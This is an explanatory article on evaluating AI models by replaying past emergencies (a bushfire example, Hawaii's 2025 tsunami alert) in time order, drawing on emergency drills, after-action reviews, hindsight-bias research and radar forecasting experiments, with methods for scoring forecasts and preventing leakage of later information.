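# Testing AI models on past emergencies by replaying the alerts and news in the order they appeared

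## What a crisis replay is and why one would run it

A crisis replay tests an AI model on the record of a past emergency. The testers gather the alerts, official bulletins and news reports published during a flood, wildfire or war and put them in chronological order. They give the model the record up to a chosen moment and ask it what is happening, what will happen next, or what someone on the spot should do. Then they add the next messages and ask again. The models tested are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

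Ordinary chatbot tests pair each question with one answer that stays correct for as long as the test is in use. In an emergency, however, advice that is sound at noon can be dangerous at one o'clock. In June 2025 reporters at CalMatters, a Californian news site, asked the public chatbot of Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, how much of the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained. It answered 50%, a figure from a 10 June update that was six days old, when the true figure had risen to 85%. That error overstated the danger, but others understate it. In July 2025 Grok wrongly told users that officials had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025).

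### A replay in three steps

An invented bushfire near an Australian town shows how a replay works. The example uses the three real levels at which New South Wales emergency services issue warnings for bushfires, floods and storms. The NSW Government's *Emergencies in NSW* lists them as Advice, Watch and Act, and Emergency Warning. A resident at work in the next town asks three times, "Is it safe to go home?"

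| Time | Latest official message | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Advice: a fire is burning 15 km west of the town; roads are open; stay informed | Yes for now, but pack a bag and keep checking, because the level can rise quickly |
| 13:00 | Emergency Warning: the wind has turned and the fire is heading for the town; stay away | No |
| 19:00 | Cancellation: the fire no longer threatens the town and police have reopened the road | Yes, by the reopened road |

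Two of the three correct answers begin with "yes", but at one o'clock a "yes" could send the resident into the fire. An answer key with a single entry can't score all three correctly. If the entry is "yes", the dangerous answer is marked correct. If it is "no", a model can get full marks by always answering "no", even though that would keep people out of their houses long after the danger has passed. This second error is also harmful. Beaty (2025) argues in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* that authorities should announce the "all clear" as deliberately as the original warning, since people cannot live in permanent alarm. A replay that stopped at the height of the fire would not test for this second error.

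Each row of the table is a decision point, a moment in the timeline at which the testers question the model. The as-of time is the time in the replay at that point, and the model may see nothing published later. At the second decision point the as-of time is 13:00, so the model may see the noon and one o'clock messages but not the evening's. A real record holds far more than one message between decision points, and much of it is irrelevant or already out of date, so part of the test is whether the model finds the message that matters. People struggle with this too. In *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a rural emergency manager describes "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise".

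The resident's question keeps the same wording throughout the replay, because if the wording changed along with the news, nobody could tell which of the two had changed the answer. When CalMatters asked Cal Fire's bot what to put in an "evacuation kit", it listed items, but when the reporters wrote "go bag" instead, it only referred them to another website. It also makes sense to ask the question several times at each decision point, because a chatbot's answers can differ from minute to minute. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) describes this happening when Grok was asked about a fake video of a bombed airport.

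### Where the model's information comes from, and how it leaks

A language model learns from a large body of text collected up to some date, called the training cutoff. On its own, the model has no information about anything that happened later, such as a fire that broke out this morning. State of the Planet (2025), the news site of Columbia University's climate school, lists outdated and incomplete training data among the limits on how much chatbots can help young people in disasters.

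Many chatbots work around the cutoff with web search. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to what the model reads before answering. Cal Fire's bot instead draws on the agency's main website and its fire-preparedness site. The outdated figure for the Ranch Fire suggests that connecting a bot to an official source doesn't guarantee a current answer.

In everyday use, the emergency comes after the model's training cutoff, so the model depends on fresh documents. A replay often uses an emergency from before the cutoff. The web is full of accounts of how it ended, and a recent model may have learned from them in training. Temporal leakage is any route by which information from after the as-of time reaches the model.

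Later information can reach the model in two ways. Retrieval leakage occurs when it appears in the documents or search results that the model receives. At the noon step of the bushfire, for example, a search might return a news page that went online at 11:40 but that its editors rewrote in the evening to describe the burnt houses. Training contamination occurs when the model has already learned about the event in training. If an official inquiry into the fire came out before the training cutoff, the model may have learned that the wind turned at one, even if every document it receives during the replay dates from the morning.

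Leakage usually makes the model look better than it is. If a model answers "no, stay away" at noon because it has seen the evening's news, the answer doesn't show how it would do in the next fire, when it won't have later news to draw on. Leakage through the documents and leakage through the model's memory also need separate defences. Strict control of the documents doesn't remove what the model remembers, and a search tool can still spoil the test by returning a page from that evening to a model with no memory of the event.

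### Facts, forecasts and advice

A frightened person may ask an AI model for facts, forecasts and safety advice without distinguishing between them. Michigan Public's *Alone in Tehran, a young Iranian turns to ChatGPT and video games* (2025) describes Roxana, a 31-year-old shop manager who consulted ChatGPT during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. On the third or fourth day, she learned from it about a current event, her government's attempts to lobby other countries. She also asked when the war would end and got a forecast that it might take 10 or 12 more days, as well as advice on where in her apartment to shelter.

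A replay can measure all three, but testers have to check them against different things. They compare a statement of fact with the record as it stood at the as-of time. To check a forecast, they also need the later record. The war lasted 12 days, so the answer Roxana got overshot by one to four days. Testers should judge advice by whether it was safe given what people could know at the time, because the outcome is a poor guide to its quality. If someone drives home at one o'clock under an Emergency Warning and finds the house untouched, they were lucky, and "yes, go home" was still bad advice.

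A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, it might give the correct warning level but then suggest that the resident go back to hose down the roof. Or it might estimate the chance of a wind change well but report the warning level from an hour earlier. A single overall score would hide these differences, which matter because the failures need different fixes.

"10 or 12 more days" is hard to score, since it carries no indication of how likely the estimate was to be right. Testers can ask instead for a probability that a particular event will happen by a particular time. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it; then average over all *N*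 questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that at noon in the bushfire the testers ask three questions:

| Question at 12:00 | Model's probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will officials issue an Emergency Warning by 18:00? | 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| Will the fire cross the highway by midnight? | 0.4 | No (0) | 0.16 |
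| Will officials cancel the warning by midnight? | 0.2 | Yes (1) | 0.64 |

The average is 0.89 ÷ 3, or about 0.30. A forecaster with no opinion, who answers 0.5 to every question, scores 0.25, so this model did slightly worse, although it favored the correct answer on two of the three questions. Its one confident wrong answer accounts for more than two-thirds of the 0.89 total.

If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest estimate. The forecaster can't reduce the second term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance. So if a model scores close to zero on a long list of questions whose answers were still uncertain at noon, the most likely explanation is leakage.

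### Who uses chatbots in an emergency

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and roughly one in four used them daily. News is a minor use. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4% of adults often got news from a chatbot, 15% sometimes did and 61% never did. For breaking news, 1% of adults in a December 2025 survey went to a chatbot first, compared with 36% who went to a preferred news organisation and 28% to a search engine, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*.

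So most people don't take their evacuation orders from ChatGPT. The 1% probably understates people's exposure to language models, though. The Star noted that Google often places AI overviews above its other search results, so some people who use a search engine read a language model's answer anyway. People can also ask chatbots a great many questions soon after a crisis begins. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, analysed more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the Israel-Iran war during its first three days. In Roxana's building, ChatGPT was at times available when Google and other search engines were not.

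Emergency agencies have begun to offer chatbots. *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, May 2025) promised "near-real-time emergency information" from Cal Fire's bot. CalMatters found that the bot could not tell users about evacuation orders. Before the launch, the agency's deputy chief of communications and a team of about four had tested it with questions they expected from the public. That was a reasonable way to check how the bot used the website as it stood that day. Replaying an earlier fire, with the agency's own updates fed in order, could have shown whether the containment figure in the bot's answers stayed current.

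Staff use chatbots behind the scenes as well. Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Language models were the most common example of AI already in use, for research, translation, incident action planning and other tasks. Some staff used personal accounts, and those who did so unofficially said they entered only public information. Several officials wanted AI to help draft public warnings. One expert described giving a model the emergency plan and the latest situation report and asking for the day's critical tasks, which is almost the same as what a replay asks of a model at a decision point. Such help has a clear appeal when more than half of local US agencies have at most one full-time employee.

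*Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most agencies do not permit their staff to use generative AI, but experts think the practice is already widespread in state and local disaster departments. After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of where high winds might threaten the coast. Nobody in these accounts has counted how often such things happen, but the accounts do show that officials and residents already ask the questions a model would face in a replay.

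### Replay or live evaluation

The alternative is a live evaluation, a test that runs while the event is still unfolding. The outcome cannot leak because it has not happened yet, and the testers see the chatbot as the public has it, web search included. But they must wait for an emergency, cannot choose what kind they get, and cannot return to the hour before a warning changed to try a better question or a newer model. A replay lets them repeat that hour as often as they like, for rare disasters as well as common ones, and give several models exactly the same documents. However, keeping later information out takes work. An agency that has to choose a chatbot before the fire season will mostly depend on replays, since the fires it cares about have not started. A live test is better for finding out how a product is performing during this week's flood.

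## How emergency drills and after-action reviews reconstruct events

Emergency services faced most of the practical problems of a crisis replay long before anyone wanted to test AI models with one. In drills, they give their own staff news of an invented disaster a piece at a time. After a real disaster, they try to work out who knew what, and when. A crisis replay releases information in stages, as a drill does, but takes its facts from a real event, as a review does, so it shares difficulties with both.

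### A drill from start to finish

In the United States, the common template for drills is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. In June 2026, FEMA moved to extend the program's reporting forms. In its Federal Register (2026) notice, FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would send in 471 responses a year and spend 14,458 hours on them, about 31 hours per response.

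The program's manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), uses "exercise" for any rehearsal and "drill" for one that tests a single operation. Some exercises are discussions around a table. In others, people do their actual jobs, such as answering phones and driving to the scene. These exercises run on a timed script.

The planners write the objectives before they choose the disaster. Each objective must be specific and measurable and have a time limit. In the manual's example, the staff of "Central City" must receive, write and send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. The planners then look for a scenario in which the staff could reasonably either meet or miss the objective. They record the facts that must not change, such as the time of the spill and the damage it did, in a document called the ground truth,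 and an adviser makes sure that nobody contradicts it during the exercise.

The script is the master scenario events list, a timeline of everything the planners will send to the players and everything they expect the players to do. An inject is a scripted message or event that the staff running the exercise introduce. They hold some "contingency injects" in reserve in case the players fail to do something the rest of the exercise depends on. For the "expected actions" on the list, the staff send nothing and watch whether the players act.

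FEMA's training guide, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2022), contains a sample list for an explosion at a railway station. This is one row of it, turned on its side:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number and time | 5, at 10:02 |
| Type and mode | Inject, by phone |
| From | Passenger 1 |
| To | Security staff at the Salt Railroad Station |
| Message | "There has been an explosion here in the rail yard!" A car carrying barrels has blown up and thrown them all over the place |
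| Expected player action | Call Salt Springs dispatch |

Fireworks simulate the blast a minute earlier. The next entry, at 10:04, is a contingency inject, used only if the fire and ambulance services have not yet heard about the incident. In it, a second passenger calls 911 to report that nobody can breathe. The first police car is due at 10:07. Without prompting, the officer should recognise the signs of chemical contamination, park upwind and uphill of the site, and put on protective gear.

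Controllers release the injects and keep the exercise moving. Some of them sit in a "simulation cell" and play everyone who isn't taking part, including Passenger 1. If the players act earlier than planned on the list, the controllers note the time and let them carry on. Evaluators record what the players do, and should know the work they are judging. In a small exercise, one person may have to be both controller and evaluator.

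The players don't see the events list. Their plan gives the objectives but not the scenario, and even the press release before an exercise omits the type of hazard. Showing players the list would reveal later events too early, as would giving a model the evening's news when the replay has only reached noon.

Evaluators record what they see on a form called an exercise evaluation guide, which the planning team draws up in advance. The form lists capability targets, meaning how much the organisation should be able to do and how fast, and the critical tasks each target requires. The four columns below come from the blank form in the course guide. The entry is an invented example of what an evaluator might write about event 5.

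| Capability target | Critical tasks | Observation notes and explanation of rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes of a first report, give dispatch everything the caller said | Call dispatch; pass on any sign of hazardous material | Security called at 10:03 and reported the explosion but not the barrels. Dispatch sent fire, police and ambulance crews with no warning of chemicals | M |

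"M" stands for "Performed with Major Challenges". An evaluator gives it when the players achieved the objective but, for example, put the public or the emergency workers in more danger. "P" means that they achieved it without challenges, "S" that they did so safely but could have worked better, and "U" that they did not achieve it. Here the crews set out in time, but they knew nothing about the chemical they were heading towards. The "M" should stand even if the barrels turn out to hold cooking oil, because security could not have known that at 10:03.

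As soon as the exercise ends, the players discuss what went well and badly in a meeting called a hotwash, and the controllers and evaluators hold their own debrief. The evaluators then merge everyone's notes into a single account of who did what, when, where and how. The HSEEP manual separates this "event reconstruction" from the search for root causes, which is sensible because people who settle on an explanation early tend to remember the facts that fit it.

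The result is an after-action report, which sorts the evaluators' observations into strengths and areas for improvement. The better observations in the course guide give a measurement and a cause. In one, a hazardous-materials team took 60 minutes to identify a substance because the detectors on its truck couldn't recognise a wide enough range. In another, staff wrongly listed 100 residents for evacuation because the staff had too little training in the software that maps toxic plumes. The organisations then meet to agree on an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. According to the manual, they should track each action until it is completed and check in later exercises that it worked.

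Scoring a drill is relatively easy because the planners wrote the problem and decided beforehand what a good response would be. But an invented emergency contains only what the planners thought of. In the drill, one passenger makes one clear phone call to the right people at 10:02. A real explosion might prompt forty calls, several of them wrong about the location, and nobody would have written an expected action next to each.

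### Reviewing a real event when everyone knows the ending

The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes rehearsals from reviews of real events, although its *Country Implementation Guidance* (2018) covers both. Countries can hold simulation exercises at any time and should do so continuously. An after-action review follows a real event, and WHO wants it held within three months of the event's end. Countries can also hold an early action review at the start of an emergency or an intra-action review at any time during it. Of the 96 after-action reviews in WHO's tally by type of event, 88 concerned epidemics and pandemics and six concerned natural disasters.

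The three-month limit exists because memories fade and staff move on, but countries often miss it. WHO supported 63 after-action reviews between 2016 and 2019. Among those with usable reports, the median gap between the end of the event and the review was 125 days, and the longest was 399.

Like delay, knowing how the event ended distorts a review, because it changes what participants think they could have foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read a short account of the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account stopped before the end and listed four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had really happened, so most of these students believed something false. All the students then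 estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the account.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Hearing that an outcome had occurred raised the students' estimates of its likelihood by 15 to 23 percentage points, whether or not it was the true outcome. It also changed which details in the account they thought had mattered. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was.

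Two further experiments in the same paper matter more for anyone who reconstructs an emergency. In one, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. In the other, he asked them to estimate what students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Both times their estimates still leaned towards the outcome they had heard. Asking people to ignore what they know is evidently not enough. (Testers have given language models much the same instruction, which goes by the name of simulated ignorance.)

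In the bushfire example, a reviewer who knows that the fire turned towards the town at one o'clock will see a clear warning in the noon weather forecast. The duty officer at noon had the same forecast and a dozen other worries, and may have had no good reason to single it out.

Researchers have developed interview methods that try to recover how an emergency looked to the duty officer at the time. One is the facilitated look-back, which Aledort and colleagues at the research institute RAND described in *Facilitated Look-Backs* (2006). A trained facilitator brings together the people who handled a public health emergency and leads them through it from the beginning, asking what they decided and why. A "no fault" rule keeps the discussion on how the system worked, without assigning blame. Without that rule, people have a strong motive to remember their judgment as better than it was.

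RAND's worked example was the American flu season of 2004–05. In October 2004 British regulators suspended a manufacturer's licence, and the United States lost nearly half of its expected vaccine. Health departments rationed what was left, but by the new year some had doses they couldn't use up. A look-back starts in October, when officials faced a shortage, anxious patients and changing federal advice, and didn't know that demand would fall. A reviewer who starts from the leftover doses instead will conclude that the rationing was too strict.

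The other method works with one person at a time. *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it, and Gary Klein and his colleagues had already used it to study how fire commanders make decisions. The interviewer asks an experienced person to choose an incident that tested their skill and to tell it from start to finish. They then build a timeline together and mark the decision points, the moments when the person chose a course of action or could have chosen a different one. They return to each decision point, and the interviewer asks what the person could see and hear at that moment, what they were trying to achieve, whether they considered anything else, and what a less experienced officer would have missed.

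The result is a timeline that notes what information the person was using at each decision point. This is nearly everything needed to specify a crisis replay. The timeline also records much more than an official log, which would show that a commander pulled a crew out of a building at 14:10 but not that the floor had felt too warm.

Both methods still depend on the memories of people who know how the event ended. Going through events in order probably helps, because it stops the conversation from starting with the disaster and working backwards. But Fischhoff's students also had the events in front of them, and knowing the outcome still biased their judgments. A dated message or recording, where one exists, is better evidence of what someone had been told than anything they say months later, although a message can't show whether they read it.

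### How good are the reports?

Research on published after-action reports suggests caution in taking replay timelines straight from them. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) applied an 11-item checklist to 24 papers that described after-action reviews in public health. The items come mostly from good practice in interview-based research. They include whether the reviewers used several sources of data and checked them against each other, looked for cases that contradicted their findings, showed the findings to the people they had interviewed, and clearly recorded how they collected and analysed the evidence. ECDC found "significant shortcomings". The reviewers often used neither the available theory of how to investigate an event nor ordinary good practice.

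A checklist of this kind measures how well a paper documents its methods, and a poorly documented review may still have reached the right conclusions. A replay, however, depends on the documentation. If a report states that "officials were aware of the risk by midday" without giving a source, a tester can't tell whether the claim came from an 11:50 email or from someone's later recollection.

Reporting practice also varies from place to place. Stoto, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Learning About After Action Reporting from the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic*, brought US state and local health departments together to compare how they had prepared their reports on the pandemic, with the aim of improving the process. Many reports never reach outsiders. Researchers could obtain reports for 42 of the 63 after-action reviews that WHO supported in 2016–2019, and for 56 of the 117 simulation exercises.

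Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that many "lessons learned" reports exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and that few people read them afterwards. This is a theory about motives and can't be true of every report, but it gives testers a reason to use a report to find the original messages and then build the timeline from those messages.

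### Forecasters and archived storms

Weather researchers avoid hindsight more neatly by testing professionals on real past events whose outcomes they don't know. A computer replays the old radar scans at their original pace on the type of workstation forecasters normally use, and the forecaster decides whether to issue a warning. The researchers call this "displaced real time" or "simulated real time", and it is the closest human precedent for replaying a crisis to an AI model.

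The best-documented series is the Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment, or PARISE, which took place in Norman, Oklahoma. The US National Weather Service's dish radars take four to six minutes to complete a full scan of a storm, while a phased array radar, which steers its beam electronically, needs about one minute. PARISE tested whether forecasters with faster scans would warn people sooner. The main measure was lead time, the number of minutes from a warning to the start of the hazard.

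| Year | Forecasters | Archived cases | Time between scans | Warning lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12, in pairs | 1, with a tornado | 43 seconds or 4.5 minutes | 11–18 minutes with fast scans, 0–6 with slow |
| 2012 | 12 | 2 with tornadoes, 2 without | 1 minute | Median 20 minutes |
| 2013 | 12, in two groups | 2, with hail or with hail and wind | 1 or 5 minutes | Median 21.5 minutes with fast scans, 17.3 with slow |
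| 2015 | 30, in three groups | 9, of several types | 1, 2 or 5 minutes | Median 17, 14.5 and 13.6 minutes |

Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus reported the 2010 experiment in *Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions*. In *Simulated NWS Tornado Warning Decisions Using Rapid-Scan Radar Data*, Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues (2013) noted the large gap in lead times and called for a bigger sample and more varied cases. The forecasters with fast scans also raised more false alarms. Because the only case included a tornado, the experiment couldn't show whether the same forecasters would have held back during a storm that produced no tornado.

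*Tornado Warning Decisions Using Phased Array Radar Data* (Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 experiment with twelve forecasters from nine offices. In two of the four cases, the right decision was not to issue a tornado warning, and all but one of the forecasters kept their false-alarm score below 0.5. Because every forecaster had the fast phased array scans, the researchers could compare the median lead time of 20 minutes only with records from everyday work. Published accounts differ on the size of the improvement. The paper's abstract put it at 6.5 minutes over the forecasters' own offices, while a later summary by some of the same researchers gave the offices' usual lead time as 7 minutes, which would make the improvement 13 minutes.

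In 2013 the researchers went back to comparing two groups, this time on hail and wind. *Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment 2013* (Bowden, Heinselman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 4.2-minute advantage of the faster scans was statistically significant. The forecasters also explained their reasoning after each case. From these accounts, *A Qualitative Analysis of NWS Forecasters' Use of Phased-Array Radar Data* (Bowden and Heinselman, 2016) concludes that the group with fast scans warned earlier because it saw the first signs of hail and wind sooner. The 2012 experiment had collected similar accounts with a procedure much like Klein's. Each forecaster watched a recording of their own screen, so they didn't have to rely on memory alone, and explained it aloud while a researcher typed up a timeline. The forecaster then picked out the key judgments and the information behind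 them.

For the last and largest experiment, in 2015, Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues invited thirty forecasters from 25 offices, with between 1 and 27 years of experience, as they report in *Forecaster Performance and Workload*. Each forecaster began with a practice case, then worked through nine real cases in random order. Before each real case they watched a video briefing on that day's weather, then worked alone, issuing whatever warnings they thought necessary. They didn't discuss the cases with each other until the end of the week. The researchers randomly divided the forecasters into three groups of ten and rotated the scan speeds so that every forecaster used all three speeds on each type of weather.

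Over all nine cases, faster scans went with longer lead times, but the difference was not statistically significant. A gap that large would turn up about one time in six even if scan speed made no difference. Wilson and colleagues then left out two cases where speed had hardly mattered and counted only the first report of severe weather in each of the others. The median lead times became 14.5, 10.5 and 5.5 minutes, and this difference was significant. But they chose which cases to drop after seeing the results, so a new experiment would probably find a smaller gap.

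The individual cases are more informative than the averages because a test on a single storm could have led to very different conclusions about the new radar depending on the storm. In one cluster of rotating storms, the median tornado lead time was 7.5 minutes with one-minute scans, 3.5 with two-minute scans and zero with five-minute scans. In a fast-moving line of storms that produced a tornado lasting about a minute, only five of the thirty forecasters issued a tornado warning beforehand, and scan speed made almost no difference. For a storm that looked threatening but never produced a tornado, one forecaster with the fastest scans issued a tornado warning, compared with four and five in the slower groups. For a thunderstorm that caused no severe weather, 26 of the thirty issued a severe thunderstorm warning.

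The researchers acknowledged that working alone with a limited set of radar products is also simpler than working in a forecast office. Their conclusion has since had some support from outside the laboratory. *Forecasters rely on phased array radar for tornado warning* (Price, 2026) describes the first operational use of a phased array radar for a tornado warning, on 28 April 2026, when the usual radar near Norman developed technical problems. A research scientist on the project said the data helped forecasters warn of a tornado at Caney, Oklahoma, earlier than they otherwise would have. This is one storm, and the account comes from the university that helped develop the radar, but it is consistent with the replay results.

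### What carries over to a model test

A crisis replay can use the events list almost unchanged. Each alert or news report becomes an inject with a time, a sender and a text, but the text is real and must not be altered. The "expected player action" becomes the sound answer at a decision point, like those in the bushfire table. Choosing the decision points is a separate problem, because a real emergency has no preset objectives.

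Contingency injects are harder to transfer to a replay. In a drill, a controller can invent a second phone call when the players miss the first. A tester who did that in a replay would be adding to the historical record. A replay also can't show the consequences of the model's advice, because that too would require inventing events. This mattered little in the weather experiments, since a storm takes the same path whether or not a forecaster warns of it. It matters more for an evacuation, where traffic depends on what people were told to do.

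Testers should write their criteria before the first answer comes in, as is done in an evaluation guide. Suppose a model tells the resident at noon to go home, pack a bag and keep checking the warnings. A tester who sets the standard after reading that answer may decide it was fine or, remembering what happened at one o'clock, that it was reckless. If the testers wrote down beforehand that a safe answer at noon must mention that the warning level can change, they have much less room to talk themselves into either view.

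HSEEP's evaluators know the script, so its drills don't show how to keep the outcome from the people who do the scoring. Fischhoff's work provides the reason for doing so. Whoever judges the quality of the noon advice should see only the messages up to noon, the question and the model's answer, so the judge shouldn't be the person who assembled the timeline. For well-known disasters, it may be hard to find a suitable judge, and changing the place names won't fool someone who remembers the event. Forecasts don't need such a judge if the model has given probabilities, because those can be scored with arithmetic.

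Another idea from the weather experiments is to include cases in which nothing happens, which would expose a model that always predicts the worst. A set of past emergencies needs some fires that went out and some tsunami warnings that officials cancelled, and the model shouldn't be able to tell these cases from the others by their opening messages.

The biggest difference between a model and a forecaster is that testers can reset the model. A person can work a storm only once without knowing how it ends, so Wilson and colleagues had to compare different people on the same storm. The forecasters' knowledge varied, with scores from 28 to 41 on a severe weather quiz they took beforehand. Forecasters also get tired, and one rated the mental workload as excessive three times because of the need for a bathroom break. A tester can give the same model the same storm at all three scan speeds, each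 time in a fresh conversation with no record of the earlier ones, and any consistent difference in the answers must come from the scans. Resetting doesn't remove what the model learned about the storm in training, though. A forecaster in the 2015 experiment could also have recognised a storm, because the nine cases were two to five years old and came from central Oklahoma, and the researchers had deliberately recruited people from the surrounding region.

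Repeated runs also reveal rare mistakes. If a model gives dangerous advice at one o'clock in 5% of its answers, the chance that ten separate runs will all look safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred runs, the chance falls to 0.6%. But those hundred runs only show how the model behaves at one moment in one fire. They don't show how it would behave in a hundred different fires, just as PARISE's one-minute tornado could not have shown what faster scans would do for the other storms.

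## Reconstructing what was known at each moment

In the weather experiments, every radar scan carried the minute at which the radar made it. Alerts and news reports are harder to put in order, because one document can have several dates and its text can change after people have read it. Hawaii's tsunami alert of 29 and 30 July 2025 shows most of the ways this can go wrong. An earthquake off the Kamchatka peninsula in eastern Russia sent waves across the Pacific, Hawaii evacuated its coasts, and Grok told people that officials had cancelled a warning that was still in force. (Times are Hawaii time, ten hours behind UTC, unless they carry another label.)

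### Four times for one document

An item in a replay can have four timestamps. The event time is when something happened, and the publication time is when someone made it public. The edit time is when someone last changed the text, and the capture time is when an archive saved a copy.

At 8:09 pm on 29 July, the gauge at Kahului on Maui measured a wave 5.7 feet above normal sea level. That reading first appears in the 9:27 pm bulletin in the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *PTWC Hawaii Messages Kamchatka 20250729* (2025). The 8:25 pm bulletin still listed 4.0 feet, so if a replay stops at 9:00 pm, the model should be given that figure. A tester who sorted the readings by when they were measured would reveal the higher figure 78 minutes early.

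Later edits to a page can do more damage. Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025) has a web address dated 29 July, but the page now opens with an update from 10:02 am on 30 July. If the as-of time were 8:00 pm on 29 July, when the waves were arriving, a filter that uses the date in the address would let the page through. The model would then read in the headline that the danger was over. A Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) page dated 29 July would cause the same problem, because it reports the end of the alert the next morning.

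The safe rule is to use only a version that testers know was public by the as-of time. A numbered bulletin carries the sender's own timestamp, and the sender corrects it by issuing another one. A web page can change at any moment, so testers need a copy that an archive captured before the as-of time. If a reporter posted a story at 7:30 pm and an archive first saved it at 9:00, a replay that stops at 8:00 has to leave it out, even though it was already public. The model then has slightly less information than the public did, which is a smaller problem than having information about how the emergency ended.

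### Official alerts

Many agencies write their alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a file format that lets a single message set off sirens, phone alerts and broadcasts. The standards body OASIS defines it in *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010). Six of its fields matter most for a replay:

| Field | What the sender enters | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| sent | Date and time of the message, with the offset from UTC | The earliest moment at which the model may see it |
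| effective | When the information takes effect; the same as "sent" if blank | Separates an alert in force from one that starts later |
| expires | When the information lapses (optional) | Ends an alert that nobody cancelled |
| msgType | "Alert", "Update" or "Cancel", among others | Shows whether the message starts, replaces or ends a warning |
| references | Sender, identifier and sent time of earlier messages | Links an update or cancellation to the alert it changes |
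| status | "Actual", "Exercise" or "Test", among others | Keeps drills out of the record |

The standard includes a sample thunderstorm warning. Radar indicated the storm at 2:54 pm, and the weather office sent the warning at 2:57, with an expiry time of 4:00. A model questioned at 2:55 must not be given the warning, although radar had already picked up the storm. By 4:05 the warning no longer applies, even though nobody has cancelled it. In another sample, an earthquake network sends a report at 8:30 pm and an update at 8:56, after a seismologist has reviewed the event. The update's "references" field identifies the first report, so a program can detect that the update replaces it.

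Testers can use these fields to work out which alerts were in force at any as-of time *t*. An alert counts if all of the following hold:

- its status is "Actual";
- its sent and effective times are no later than *t*;
- its expiry time is after *t*;
- no update or cancellation sent by *t* refers to it.

Testers leave out messages sent after *t*, because a cancellation at six o'clock doesn't change what people knew at five. If the sender left the expiry time blank, the standard lets each recipient decide when the message expires, so testers should set their own rule before they start. The resulting list of messages in force at *t* goes in the answer key. The model can still read the older messages, as residents could.

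In the United States, FEMA's *IPAWS Archived Alerts* contains CAP messages since June 2012, sent by more than 1,450 authorities through the national alert system. Each record includes the original message. Testers should use the time in that message, not the time the record appeared in the archive, because FEMA waits 24 hours before adding each alert so that nobody mistakes it for a live one. FEMA doesn't check the content, so some records contain human errors. The archive also omits alerts sent only over the traditional broadcast system, according to TV Technology's *FEMA Makes Archive of IPAWS Alerts Available*.

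The Iowa Environmental Mesonet (IEM) at Iowa State University archives the National Weather Service's text bulletins and labels each with its issuing office and a UTC time. IEM's *NWS Text Products by Date and Issuance Center or PIL* describes the archive's coverage as very good since 2008, probably incomplete for 2002–2007 and sometimes sparse for 1983–2001. IEM also deletes many routine observations after about a week, so a tester may need another source for an airport's hourly wind readings during an old fire.

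The National Weather Service's page *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami* gathers bulletins from several warning centres, along with sea-level records and saved social media posts. Testers should extract the bulletins and not show the model the page itself, because it also lists field surveys from after the tsunami, and at least one later copy has a banner about an unrelated storm in Hawaii.

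### News reports and background

CC-News is a public collection of news pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Common Crawl has released the capture files daily since 2016. The *infini news corpus* lets users search 1.36 billion of these articles, captured between August 2016 and April 2026, by exact phrase. It also keeps each article's address and capture time. A tester can search it for "tsunami warning" and discard every copy captured after the as-of time.

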